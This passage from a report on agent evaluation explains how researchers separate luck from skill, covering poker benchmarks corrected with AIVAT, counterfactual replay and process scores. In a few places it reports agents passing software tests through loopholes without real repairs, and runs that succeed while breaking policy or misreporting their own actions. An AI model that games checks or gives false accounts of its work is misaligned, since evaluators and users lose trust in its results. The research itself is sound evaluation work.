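In 2019, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals and lost 70 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 88. After the AIVAT correction, its result was +48 with a standard error of 25. The two figures are consistent, since a player with a true edge of 48 could easily finish 10,000 hands at −70. The corrected figure is 1.9 standard errors above zero, and a result at least that high would happen about 3% of the time if Pluribus had no edge.

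Most of that gain in precision depended on knowing Pluribus's strategy. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, reanalysed the public records of the same hands, which don't include the program's action probabilities. An established method that corrects for the cards alone reduced the standard error only from 88 to 85.

### Language models against a poker program

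In March 2026, Provost and colleagues at GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training software, applied AIVAT to language models. Each model played 5,000 hands against the company's program, GTO Wizard AI, whose strategy the evaluator knows. The program approximates a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat on average in a two-player game. Two models finished well ahead in chips. The table shows how AIVAT's correction changed their results, in mbb/hand.

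| | GPT-5.4 (Extra High reasoning) | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips won | +291 | +209 |
| After averaging over the program's private cards | +55 | +56 |
| Luck of the cards | +96 | +72 |
| Luck of the program's actions | +138 | +188 |
| Corrected result (± one standard error) | −178 ± 37 | −204 ± 44 |

The last row is the second row minus the two kinds of luck, apart from rounding. Both models would have looked several times better than a strong professional if judged by their chips, but they were losing players who got lucky.

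Provost and colleagues also ran control agents, including one that folds whenever it can, which lost 646 ± 17 mbb/hand. Grok 4 lost 600 ± 77, which isn't clearly better than the folding agent, and the older GPT-4 lost 1,362 ± 131.

Li, Wang and Huang (2026) used the same opponent to test whether written expertise helps. Their scaffold, *PokerSkill*, classifies the cards and the betting so far, looks up advice written by experienced players, and gives the model a short list of sensible actions. They ran it in April and May 2026, with at least 5,000 hands for each agent. They estimated that correcting for chance reduced variance about 30-fold, making 5,000 corrected hands as informative as about 150,000 uncorrected ones. At $70 to $300 per thousand hands, playing 150,000 would have cost $10,500 to $45,000 per agent.

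| Agent | Plain prompt (mbb/hand) | With PokerSkill (mbb/hand) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (XHigh reasoning) | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
| The rules alone, taking the first permitted action | – | −132 ± 19 |

The rules without any language model do as well as GPT-5.5 with a plain prompt, so the models' own contribution should be measured against the bottom row. The paper describes its ± figures as one standard error in one place and as 95% intervals in another. Either way, GPT-5.5 adds something to the rules, but the result for Claude Opus 4.7 is too noisy to tell whether it does. If the figures are standard errors, the advantage of Opus 4.6 over the rules is also uncertain. Even after a 30-fold reduction in variance, 5,000 hands is a small sample for separating agents whose results are this close.

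A precise score against one opponent also leaves some weaknesses unmeasured. In rock-paper-scissors, every strategy breaks even against an opponent that picks at random, including always playing rock. GTO Wizard AI is close to such an opponent, and it doesn't adapt to the other player. The benchmark therefore penalises moves that lose chips against near-perfect play, but not predictable ones. For example, when the opponent opens with a bet, GPT-5.3 raises only with its very best cards, so an observant human could tell what it holds. By contrast, Slumbot, an older program that many researchers have used as an opponent, may have gaps to exploit because it plans for a limited set of bet sizes. An agent that found one would still win after any correction for luck, and the score alone wouldn't show why.

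### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

An ordinary 95% interval is badly misleading if evaluators keep checking the score and stop once the result looks significant, as they may want to when every hand costs money. Each check is another chance for noise to produce a significant result. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) simulated 2,000 leaderboard entries with a true edge of zero. Someone who checked after every hand from the 30th onwards, and stopped at the first significant result, would have declared an edge for 61% of them within 5,000 hands, with half of those false claims coming within 59 hands.

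AV-AIVAT combines the AIVAT correction with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one after each hand, built so that with 95% probability *all* of them contain the true value. The evaluator can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop at any time. The value estimates can improve during the match, as long as the evaluator fixes the estimate for each hand before it begins.

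The paper applies AIVAT to 71,439 hands from 15 runs of language-model agents against GTO Wizard AI. AIVAT reduced the variance by a median factor of 54 (range 24 to 86). This median is higher than the 30-fold figure in *PokerSkill* and well above the tenfold saving that Provost and colleagues give, which matches the original 2016 result. Narrowing the interval to one big blind either side took a median of 74 times as many hands with uncorrected scores as with corrected ones.

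The 74-fold saving is for an interval too wide to distinguish an agent that folds every hand from one that breaks even (one big blind is 1,000 mbb). The ratio should stay roughly similar at finer precision, since it depends mostly on the variance, but the number of hands needed rises steeply. The interval is also only asymptotically valid, so its guarantee holds in the limit of many hands. In the simulation with no true edge, it raised a false alarm in 10.4% of entries instead of the intended 5%, though this is far better than 61%. It detected an added edge of 100 mbb/hand in 81% of entries within 5,000 hands.

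The paper also tests an interval whose guarantee is exact for any number of hands, and there the saving shrinks to a factor of 1.37. The exact interval has to allow for the largest result a hand could possibly produce. If no result can exceed B, its half-width after t hands is at least

4 × B × ln(2/0.05) / t

With B set to 200 big blinds, the evaluator needs at least 2,951 hands to get within one big blind, however little the corrected results vary. Nobody has proved that corrected results in this form of poker stay below 200 big blinds, so even the factor of 1.37 has no exact guarantee. The researchers did prove such a limit for the tiny Leduc game.

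### When the value estimate has seen the results

AIVAT is provably unbiased with any value estimate, provided the evaluator chose the estimate without using the hands it will correct. To show how badly AIVAT can fail otherwise, Kim and Sandholm ran an optimisation program on the 10,000 Pluribus hands. The program adjusted the estimated value of every situation that occurred in them, or could have, to make the corrected results vary as little as possible. All fourteen players in the data, including Pluribus, then appeared to be winning more than 2,000 mbb/hand, most with standard errors below 70. They cannot all have been winning, because one player's winnings are another's losses.

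Kim and Sandholm tuned AIVAT's adjustment for luck to produce conclusions they had chosen in advance. For each player, they found one set of values that "proved" the player was winning and another that "proved" the player was losing, both with overwhelming statistical significance. For Pluribus, the two results were 93 standard errors above zero and 95 below. With so many adjustable values, someone can fit the correction to chance patterns in the data almost at will. Kim and Sandholm know of no published use of AIVAT that fitted the values to the evaluation data in this way, and they don't dispute the original Pluribus result (Sandholm co-developed the program). They advise fixing the value estimate before seeing the evaluation data.

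An estimate made without using the hands it corrects can still be poor. When Kim and Sandholm trained one on other hands from the same match, using only 1,000 at a time, the correction raised the standard error for Pluribus from 88 to 99, as with the backwards estimate in the 100-chip pot. Giving less weight to hands where the estimate was uncertain lowered the standard error to 75. They report that this requires 43% fewer hands than their unweighted correction, but it requires only about 27% fewer than no correction. Weighting can also introduce a bias, which they estimate at 3 mbb/hand here.

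### What other tests lack

Outside games, evaluators rarely know the probabilities of chance events. A coding agent may fail because a server timed out, but no rules specify the chance of a timeout. Leaving the timeout uncorrected only adds noise to the score, whereas correcting for it with a guessed probability can bias the score while making it look more precise, as with the player credited with 90 chips instead of 80.

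An explicit strategy is also hard to obtain for a language model that reasons before it acts, because the probability of any one action is a sum over all the reasoning the model might have written. The poker benchmarks avoid this problem by using the opponent's strategy instead. An agent repairing software has no such opponent, although a simulated customer could serve as one if the tester specified the probability of everything the customer might do.

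Estimating value well also takes work. GTO Wizard AI learned by playing hundreds of millions of hands against itself, and few people could estimate the value of a half-finished software repair. Each poker hand also starts afresh with full stacks, whereas an agent running a business carries its money and mistakes from one day to the next, so the tester has one long run instead of thousands of short ones over which the remaining noise can average out. However, if the tester can restore the environment to the moment before a random event, rerunning the agent from there estimates the same expected values without a formula, but this requires many more runs.

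## Replaying a run from an earlier point

Rerunning a whole task shows how often an agent succeeds, but not which steps decided the outcome of a particular run. Counterfactual replay can show this. A tester restores the run to an earlier step, changes or resamples the agent's action there, and lets the agent continue to the end several times. Unlike the poker correction AIVAT, this method needs no known probabilities or value estimates, but the tester must be able to restore the environment exactly.

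### Restore, check, change, continue

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, a benchmark for diagnosing agents' failures, use this procedure:

1. The tester picks a step t in a recorded run and restores the environment, along with everything the agent had read and written, to the moment before it.
2. The tester checks that the restored state matches the record. Canale and Soulis start the environment afresh, re-execute every recorded action, and require each response to match the original byte for byte.
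3. A replacement action a′ takes the place of the agent's own action, a_t.
4. The same agent continues on its own to the end, k times, and the checker scores each continuation.
5. The tester does all this again with the original action a_t and compares the two success rates.

Replaying the original action is a placebo, like the dummy pill in a drug trial. The agent's later choices are partly random, so a failed run may succeed at the second try whatever the tester changes. If Y_j is 1 when continuation j succeeds and 0 when it fails,

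effect of a′ at step t = (1/k) × Σ Y_j(t, a′) − (1/k) × Σ Y_j(t, a_t)

Canale and Soulis use five continuations for each sum and call the result causal repair. When they restarted failed runs at random steps with the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without this placebo, a diagnosis that changed nothing would have got credit for those successes.

Some testers replay an agent's recorded results instead of restoring the environment directly. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) restart the whole system, intercept its calls to models and tools, and return the recorded results until they reach the chosen step. They collected 536 failures of multi-agent systems. Even at temperature 0, rerunning a task from the beginning reproduced the same failure only 68.0% of the time. Replaying the record raised this to 80.8%. Up to three unguided reruns fixed 6.9%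 of the failures, whereas a single correction at a suspicious step fixed 20.1%. The 6.9% is a useful comparison but not a placebo, because an agent restarted from the beginning has different chances to recover than one restarted at the corrected step.

### A successful run, step by step

Replay at every step of a run can split its result into parts. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, a paper on how programs learn from their results, treat the environment's randomness as the moves of an imaginary second player. Let V be the agent's chance of success before it acts, and Q its chance once it has acted but before the environment responds. Then

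result = V at the start + Σ (Q − V) + Σ (next V − Q)

The intermediate values cancel, so the right-hand side always adds up to the result. Pan and Schölkopf use "skill" for the effects of the agent's actions (Q − V) and "luck" for the effects of the environment's responses (next V − Q). AIVAT subtracts luck terms of the same kind for the cards.

Suppose the agent looking for the signed Hamburg lease can also ask a simulated colleague, whose replies vary. In this invented run, it passes:

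| Event | Chance of success afterwards | Change in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run starts | 60% | – | – |
| The agent asks the colleague instead of searching | 45% | −15 | Agent |
| The colleague happens to know the file's name | 85% | +40 | Environment |
| The agent opens the file and checks the signature | 90% | +5 | Agent |
| The store opens the file without timing out | 95% | +5 | Environment |
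| The agent copies the file | 95% | 0 | Agent |
| The copy goes through | 100% | +5 | Environment |

The agent's actions lowered its chance of success by 10 percentage points overall, and the environment's responses raised it by 50. The outcome score is 1, the same as for an agent that searched the store and compared the files.

To estimate the 60%, the tester restores the start and lets the agent act freely. To estimate the 45%, the tester makes the agent ask the colleague again but lets the colleague give a new reply. This is Canale and Soulis's placebo, in which the original action is followed by fresh continuations. They subtract the placebo's success rate when they study a failure, but for a success, that rate is what the tester wants to measure.

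### Lucky compared with whom?

The table compares each action with what the same agent would do on average, so the effects of an agent's actions average zero over many runs. In the terms of section 1, the quantity labeled skill in Pan and Schölkopf's formula is therefore another kind of luck, because it comes from the agent happening to draw one of its better actions.

For example, suppose the last decision in a software repair is between a thorough fix, which works 90% of the time, and a quick patch, which works 40% of the time. The agent chooses the thorough fix only one time in ten, so its average is 45%. In the recorded run it chose the thorough fix. The value of that choice depends on the baseline:

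| Baseline | Its chance of success | Value of choosing the thorough fix |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker agent that always patches | 40% | +50 points |
| The agent's own average | 45% | +45 points |
| An expert that always fixes thoroughly | 90% | 0 |

A buyer who wants to know how the agent will do next time should count the 45 points as luck, because the agent will patch nine times out of ten. Compared with the weaker agent, the good choice gained 50 points in this run. Only 5 of those points are skill, because the agent's choices beat the weaker agent's by 5 points on average over many runs. The other 45 are luck in what the agent happened to choose. Anyone reporting a replay study therefore has to state whose average they used, just as anyone making a claim about skill has to state the range of tasks it covers.

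### Redrawing one step redraws the rest

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes an open-source tool for finding the step that decided a run. The tester can redraw the agent's action, force a particular action, replace the environment's response, edit what the agent has read so far, or hand the rest of the run to another model. Redrawing is the basic intervention because it changes neither the agent nor its situation.

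Redrawing a step also redraws the steps after it, so the size of the effect can't show which step mattered. Suppose the guessing agent from section 1 lists the folder, picks one of the four files at random, copies it, and passes. If the tester redraws the copying step, the agent still passes every time, and if the tester redraws the pick, it passes 25% of the time. But redrawing the routine step of listing the folder also lowers the success rate to 25%, because the agent then has to pick again. Shah's rule is to choose the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero, which here is the pick. For the agent that reads and compares the files, redrawing any step would leave the success rate close to 95% or above.

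The rule identifies only one step, but some results depend on two. Suppose a run fails only if both of two steps go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing the earlier step also redraws the later one, so the failure rate falls from 100% to 9%, a drop of 91 points. Redrawing only the later step lowers it by 70 points. The two drops add up to 161 points, although the total effect can't exceed 91. Shah's tool can also compute Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each step's effect over every combination of the other steps being fixed or redrawn. Here it gives each step 45.5 points. In Shah's test of a similar case, the estimates were 44 and 45 points, and about zero for a third step that made no difference.

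Both of Shah's tests used an artificial model with a known answer, and the demonstrations use mocked tools. Artificial cases are a sensible first check, since nobody knows the right answer for a real run. But they don't show how well the tool works on real agents, whose runs may have dozens of interacting steps.

### Scoring a diagnosis by its consequences

Canale and Soulis tested replay on a larger scale in October 2026. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents based on small models issued refunds, handled product recalls and corrected stock records. An exact checker compared the final state with the expected one. They kept 62 failed runs, all on tasks that the same agent usually failed again on fresh attempts. Each of thirteen models then read every failed run and proposed one replacement action at one step. The researchers removed or shortened any free text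 in the replacement so that the diagnosing model couldn't use it to send the agent instructions.

Grok 4.7 scored highest. After its corrections, 55.8% of continuations succeeded, and its causal repair was 51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63). Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, with 32.3, but reached 47.4 when allowed to reason longer. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

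In one run, the agent paid a customer several refunds for late deliveries but then sent an e-mail that lacked something the checker required. Seven models proposed a better e-mail, and all five continuations then succeeded, compared with one of five under the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund one step earlier, and none of its continuations succeeded. Yet the placebo at that earlier step, which left the refund alone and let the agent write its e-mail again, succeeded three times out of five. This suggests that the faulty e-mail was partly bad luck, but five continuations are too few to reliably distinguish a success rate of three in five from one in five.

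Earlier benchmarks score a diagnosis by whether it names the same step as an annotator. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that always naming the last step is correct in 67% to 96% of cases on such benchmarks. Under replay, GPT-6.1 Sol's causal repair fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points when they forced it to correct the last step. Replay doesn't always identify the original mistake. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, correcting either step can rescue the run, and both corrections get credit.

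### Deleting what a search agent has read

In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) changed what an agent had read rather than what it did, a method they call counterfactual trajectory exploration. Their agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and could search up to four times to answer questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. On a sample of 1,000 questions, they deleted one document at a time from what the agent had read and reran the rest of the run at temperature 0, which gave 23,322 results. For each deletion, they measured the change in the accuracy of the final answer, the quality of the next search, and the number of turns.

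For one question, the agent had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. It found a passage naming the governor as Linda Lingle, searched for that name, and found the party. The first passage doesn't mention a party, so it doesn't answer the question by itself, but without it the agent wouldn't have known whom to search for. A success like this would be partly luck if the agent's first search seldom turned up the name.

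The median deletion had no effect on any of the three measures. Combining the measures, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rate 36.9% of the documents as helpful on balance. Nearly all of these (35.7% of all documents) did not help a model that read them in isolation. A document's value in isolation had almost no correlation with its value to the agent (−0.026).

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report no control condition, however, and they continued the run only once after each deletion. Deleting a document improved the final answer by an average of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.41. Results like these could arise if almost any change to the text alters what the agent does next, for better or worse. Noise of that kind would also produce a correlation near zero. The researchers acknowledge that temperature 0 doesn't make the agent fully repeatable, but expect the remaining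 noise to average out. Averaging would remove it from a mean effect, but not from the share of documents that score above zero. To find out how much of the 36.9% is noise, they could rerun the trajectories with nothing deleted, or delete only documents that are plainly irrelevant.

### Matching snapshots that continue differently

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, November 2026) proposes a reporting standard for claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. Under this standard, anyone making such a claim should restore a state from the run, change only that part of the history, and continue the agent from there. Inferring the cause from the transcript isn't enough, because a reader can't distinguish a cause from something that merely happened in the same run. The researcher should also publish a replay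 certificate, which is a measured rate of agreement between continuations from the restored state and a reference run that was never restored or edited.

Their experiment shows why they want a measurement. They took 24 states from a benchmark in which tools fail at random and let a fixed script, with no language model, continue from each. The table shows how many of the 24 states had continuations that differed.

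| Comparison | Tools fail 5% of the time | Tools fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Two complete runs with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Restored snapshot and original run | 9 | 20 |
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 | 0 |
| Restored snapshot, including its place in the random sequence, and original run | 0 | 0 |

A seed determines a long sequence of random numbers, which the environment uses in order during a run. The snapshots matched the original state in everything they recorded, but they did not record the environment's position in the sequence. All five copies restarted the sequence from the beginning, so they matched one another but differed from the original. A tester who compared only the copies would have approved the restoration. Comparing outcomes would not have revealed the problem either, because the script retried failed tools until they worked and every continuation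 ended with the same result. Nobody has measured whether such differences matter when a language model makes the decisions.

The tester should restore the place in the random number sequence when checking a snapshot, but not when measuring luck, because restoring it would give every continuation the same draws. Once the check has succeeded, the tester should give each continuation a new seed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp likewise distinguish exact replay from continuations that only need to have the same distribution of results.

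Few studies yet meet the proposed standard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify summaries of 41 papers on agents' failures. One model identified a single paper that restored a working state and continued the same agent, and the other identified three. None of the replay methods they reviewed reports a measured certificate. *ReplayRCA* comes close by checking each response byte for byte against the original run, in an environment whose tools involve no chance. The proposed standard's authors haven't yet run the full experiment they designed to go with it.

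### From failures to successes

Most of this research explains failures. *Causal Agent Replay* looks for the step that caused a failure, and *CausalFlow* (2026) repairs failed runs by changing individual steps. Developers have an obvious reason to investigate a failed run, but people seldom look further into one that passed.

Studying a success is simpler than studying a failure in one respect, because the tester doesn't have to think of a better action. The tester has the agent choose again from an earlier point and counts how often it still succeeds. The count must exclude the recorded success, since the tester chose that run because it succeeded. Replaying doesn't rule out a loophole any more than repeating the whole run does, because the agent can exploit it again each time. The tester has to suspect the loophole and change the environment's response instead.

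While choosing runs for their benchmark, Canale and Soulis also tested 65 successful ones. They replayed each run up to and including its first irreversible action, such as a refund or an e-mail, and let the agent continue from there five times. In 24 of the 65, at least two of the five continuations failed. Some of those agents may have been unlucky in the replay, since an agent with a true success rate of 80% would fail at least two of five about a quarter of the time. The runs also came from small models on the harder half of the benchmark's difficulty levels, so the proportion may not hold for other agents. Even so, many of these successes were far from secure when the agent first did something it couldn't undo.

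In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of replay on agents that operate desktop software by mouse and keyboard. They repeated each successful run's exact actions three times, without letting the agent react to the screen, and kept the run only if all three replays succeeded. Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, an average of 64.4% of the steps sampled from the successful runs remained. The share was 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a Windows benchmark but only 18% for the small model UI-TARS-1.5-7B on OSWorld.

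The lost 36% does not measure luck precisely. A fixed list of mouse clicks can fail because a window opens a second late, whereas an agent watching the screen would wait. As with sticky actions in Atari games, some loss is normal even for an agent that reacts well. To separate luck from this fragility, Bang and colleagues would have to let the agent choose its actions again in each replay.

### When the past can't be restored

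A restored environment can look right and still be wrong. Bang and colleagues give the example of two environments with identical screenshots but different configuration files. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that copying a database's old files back could have no effect, with no error message, because the running program kept using a version it held in memory. The agent's own memory has to match as well. *Planarian* (2026), a system for saving and restoring agents' work, is designed to restore files on the machine, data held elsewhere and the agent's context consistently with one another. A restart that loses a model's private reasoning could also weaken the agent, as happened in the standard setup for ARC-AGI-3.

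Live services and irreversible actions make replay harder. A tester can't restore yesterday's web pages unless somebody saved them, or recall an e-mail that a customer has read. Repeating the recorded actions may also place an order twice. *Belayer* (2026), which recovers agents' environments after crashes, avoids this by preventing agents from changing outside systems. A survey by Liu and Li (2026), *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing services as the main limits on how precisely replay can compare two versions of a run. A simulated copy of the outside world avoids all three, but the estimate of luck then depends on how well the simulation matches the real frequency of timeouts and unhelpful replies.

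Hosted language models can't be replayed exactly either. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent the same requests to a hosted model with the same seed, the text matched in none of four comparisons, while a model on a server they controlled matched in all 34. A tester can still estimate a success rate, which needs only repeated draws from the same agent. But if the provider changes the model between the recording and the replay, the tester is measuring a different agent.

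Discarding runs that don't replay correctly can bias the result. Bang and colleagues found that replays sometimes diverged from the record because of timing. They retried these replays up to three times and excluded runs that still failed. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of how agents recover from mistakes, but in a study of luck it would remove successes that depended on timing. Running more continuations doesn't correct this kind of error. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which uses replay to calculate training rewards, likewise notes that when restoration is imperfect, averaging reduces random noise but generally can't remove a systematic shift.

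Where restoration works, the main constraint is the number of continuations. With five continuations per action and success rates near 50%, the difference between two actions has a standard error of 32 points. In the invented lease run, detecting the 40-point jump when the colleague knew the file's name would take about 18 continuations on each side, and detecting the 5-point gain from checking the signature would take about 680.

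Each continuation can be much shorter than a full run. Canale and Soulis's 6,258 continuations averaged about six steps, whereas the failed runs averaged 66. The whole study still took 66,074 calls to language models and 822 million tokens of input. Averaging over many runs also reduces the number of continuations needed for each. When Canale and Soulis recalculated their scores over the 62 failures with one continuation instead of five, a model's score changed by only 3.2 points on average. Estimating how much luck there is in an agent's successes in general therefore takes much less computation than deciding whether one particular success was lucky.

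## Scoring how the agent worked

A process score measures how well an agent worked. Unlike counterfactual replay, it requires only the trajectory of a finished run. If agents that work badly usually succeed only by chance, a low process score on a passing run suggests luck. But a messy method can also work every time, and a careful agent can pass by luck.

### Four kinds of process score

Process scores differ in what they compare a trajectory with. The table applies the main kinds to the search for the signed Hamburg lease.

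| What the score measures | In the lease task | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones reached | Whether the agent found the right folder, opened the signed lease and copied it | An agent that takes another route loses points |
| Rules obeyed | Whether it kept out of confidential folders and reported truthfully what it copied | A trivial breach may count as much as a serious one |
| Similarity to known good solutions | Whether its steps resemble those of earlier runs that passed | Unusual methods score badly, and a shortcut that earlier runs took scores well |
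| Expert or model judgement | Whether an experienced reader would call the search careful | The result or the agent's writing style may sway the reader |

Milestones help most when full success is rare. Suppose an agent opens the right file in 10% of runs and then copies it correctly in 10% of the runs that get that far, so its chance of success is 1%. A tester who makes 100 complete runs has a 37% chance of seeing no successes. The tester could instead make 100 attempts at the first half and 100 at the second, starting each second-half attempt with the right file already open. Multiplying the two pass rates gives an estimate of the overall success rate with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the complete runs. This method works only if every successful run passes through the milestone. An agent that reads the file's location in an e-mail and copies the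 file without opening it would be counted as failing the first half, and the estimate would be too low.

Some process scores fit these rows only loosely. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions, which measures effort rather than method. KellyBench, a betting benchmark covered in the next section, uses a written rubric based on expert judgement.

### AgentLens

Sahoo and colleagues built AgentLens to compare software repairs with known good solutions. They collected 2,614 runs on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using the OpenHands scaffold and eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Only 47 tasks had the five passing runs the method requires. That left 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed.

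AgentLens works in three steps and doesn't call a language model:

1. It labels each action as exploration (searching and reading), implementation (editing), verification (running tests or checking an edit) or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). The label can depend on what came before. Reading a test file may count as exploration before the agent has edited anything and as verification afterwards.
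2. It merges five passing runs of the same task into a reference graph. Runs share a path while their actions are equivalent and branch where they differ. Two actions can be equivalent without being identical, for example if they read overlapping parts of the same file. The run being scored is never part of its own reference.
3. It compares the run with the graph and computes a quality score from 0 to 100.

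AgentLens's labels are fairly reliable. Five software engineers and two language models labelled a sample of 200 actions and reached a consensus on 192 of them. AgentLens matched 93.8% of those consensus labels.

With each component on a scale from 0 to 1, the quality score is

q = 25 × coverage + 25 × coherence + 18 × stages + 12 × order + 10 × alignment + 10 × outcome

Coverage is the share of steps on the best-matching path through the graph that the run also took. Stages is the share of the reference's kinds of action that the run matched at least once, and order is how closely its sequence of labels follows the reference. Alignment measures whether the individual steps match and come in roughly the right order. Outcome is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Coherence depends on the run alone:

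coherence = [forward / (forward + backward)] × (1 − retries / transitions)

A move from exploring to editing or from editing to testing counts as forward, and a move from testing back to exploring counts as backward. A retry repeats much the same action. A run with six forward moves, two backward moves and four retries in 12 transitions has a coherence of about 0.5.

A passing run is Ideal if it scores at least 70, Solid from 47 up to 70, and a "Lucky Pass" below 47. By these cutoffs, 229 passing runs were Ideal (20.2%), 785 were Solid (69.1%) and 122 were Lucky Passes (10.7%). A fixed set of rules then sorted the Lucky Passes into five categories:

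| Category | Lucky Passes | Share | Average steps | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | 34.4% | 35.6 | Retries and loops until an attempt works |
| Incomplete repair | 41 | 33.6% | 12.1 | Little overlap with the reference repairs |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | 15.6% | 3.2 | A quick edit and no test |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | 12.3% | 15.5 | A legitimate repair by another route |
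| Excessive exploration | 5 | 4.1% | 50.4 | Long, unfocused reading |

The models differed widely, and every model's rank changed when Sahoo and colleagues ranked them by the average quality of their passing runs instead of by pass rate:

| Model | Lucky Passes, share of passing runs | Pass rate (rank) | Quality of passing runs (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 87.9% (1) | 66.2 (2) |
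| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 86.8% (2) | 67.4 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7% | 77.3% (3) | 56.7 (6) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 19.4% | 64.6% (4) | 56.1 (7) |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.2% | 59.9% (5) | 54.7 (8) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 15.3% | 45.9% (6) | 58.3 (5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6% | 42.9% (7) | 59.2 (4) |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 34.9% (8) | 63.4 (3) |

GPT-4o's third-place ranking is based only on the runs that passed, which were one-third of its total. Sahoo and colleagues present the quality score as a supplement to the pass rate, not a replacement.

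### Whether Lucky Passes are lucky

AgentLens calls a success with a weak process a Lucky Pass. It doesn't measure chance, and some of the runs it labels this way clearly weren't lucky. In one, GPT-4.1 made the right one-line edit to Django and confirmed it with tests at step 43, then explored for another 57 steps to no purpose. The run used 2.6 million tokens, a serious waste of money.

To test whether Lucky Passes are really lucky, someone would have to check whether a model that earns one on a task passes that task less often in its other runs than a model that earns an Ideal pass. The 1,815 runs average about five per model and task, which is enough for a rough test, but Sahoo and colleagues don't report one. Two of their other results offer indirect evidence, and neither suggests luck. First, Claude Opus 4.6 earned six Lucky Passes on one task from the code library scikit-learn, all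 for short repairs that it never tested. It averaged about five attempts per task, so six passes by the same method look more like a habit that works than like luck. Second, the correlation between a task's failure rate and the average quality of its passing runs was zero. If low quality were a sign of luck, passing runs should score lower on tasks that agents usually fail, because more of the successes there would be lucky. However, this comparison pools eight models and could hide a link within any one of them.

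Some Lucky Passes may instead be loophole successes. One task, a repair to the Python library Requests, produced 16 of the 122. Sahoo and colleagues describe two passing runs on it, by GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex, in which the agent never edited the program's source code. SWE-bench's tests are supposed to fail until someone repairs the fault, so either these tests passed without a repair or AgentLens missed one. Sahoo and colleagues also say that gaps in the tests let the 41 incomplete repairs pass. If they are right, those agents could pass in the same way every time. But AgentLens inferred from the trajectories that the repairs were incomplete, and further tests of the repaired programs would be better evidence.

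The quality score also largely measures how closely a run resembles other passing runs. Of the 90 points that don't depend on the outcome, 65 are for this similarity and only 25 are for coherence. This explains why valid alternative repairs make up 12.3% of Lucky Passes. It may also explain why Ideal runs wasted more steps than Lucky Passes, about 13 per run compared with 7, when we multiply how often each kind of waste occurred by the average number of steps it wasted. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the more frequent loops and repeats in Ideal runs to their greater length and thoroughness. Lucky Passes did waste more steps on blind retries. An agent that goes back to read more code after a test fails also loses coherence points for moving backward, although a careful engineer would do the same.

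The cutoff of 47 comes from a second AgentLens score, f. Sahoo and colleagues chose f's weights to separate passes from failures as well as possible in 278 earlier runs. The best dividing line for f was 46.4. They rounded it up to 47 and applied it to q, which has different components and includes 10 points for passing. A passing run is therefore a Lucky Pass when its other points total less than 37. More than half of the failed runs (54.9%) scored at least 40 on those same components, so by this measure their process was better than that of every Lucky Pass. Some of those failures may be bad beats (see section 1), but their high scores could also mean that q is a poor guide to which methods work.

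Sahoo and colleagues checked how well f predicts the outcome on the 1,815 runs. It scored a random passing run above a random failed run 76.6% of the time (an AUROC of 0.766). A simpler method, which compares each run with other passing runs one at a time and keeps the closest match, reached 0.805. The researchers reply that the simpler method returns only a number, whereas the graph shows at which step a run left the known solutions. That is a good reason to use the graph for diagnosis. But since f makes many mistakes, a passing run with a low score may be a lucky success or a run that f scored wrongly.

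They also answered several likely objections with further checks:

- Leaving out the valid alternative repairs lowers the share of Lucky Passes from 10.7% to 9.4% and doesn't change the order of the models by Lucky rate.
- On the 22 tasks that all eight models solved at least once, the quality ranking is the same, so GPT-4o's third place doesn't come from having solved only easy tasks.
- Excluding a model's own runs from the reference lowers the quality scores of seven models, by up to 4 points, and GPT-4o comes third.
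- Changing the thresholds for treating two actions as equivalent makes almost no difference.

The choice of reference runs matters more. With newly drawn references that excluded the scored model's own runs, the share of Lucky Passes was 8.3%. Removing Lucky Passes from the references as well raised it to 9.2%. These checks all test how stable the label is, so they can't show whether it identifies luck. They do make the label more credible as a measure of unusual or untidy work, which may be reason enough not to train a model on such runs (section 9).

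### Corrupt success

Checking rules doesn't require a known good solution. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use the term "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the right end state but breaks a rule on the way. They ran three models four times on each airline and retail task in τ-bench. GPT-5 then judged every trajectory on six conditions:

- the agent's actions followed the company's policy
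- its statements about the policy were true
- its account of what it had done matched its tool calls
- the prices, times and other data it quoted matched the tools' output
- it respected the customer's stated wishes
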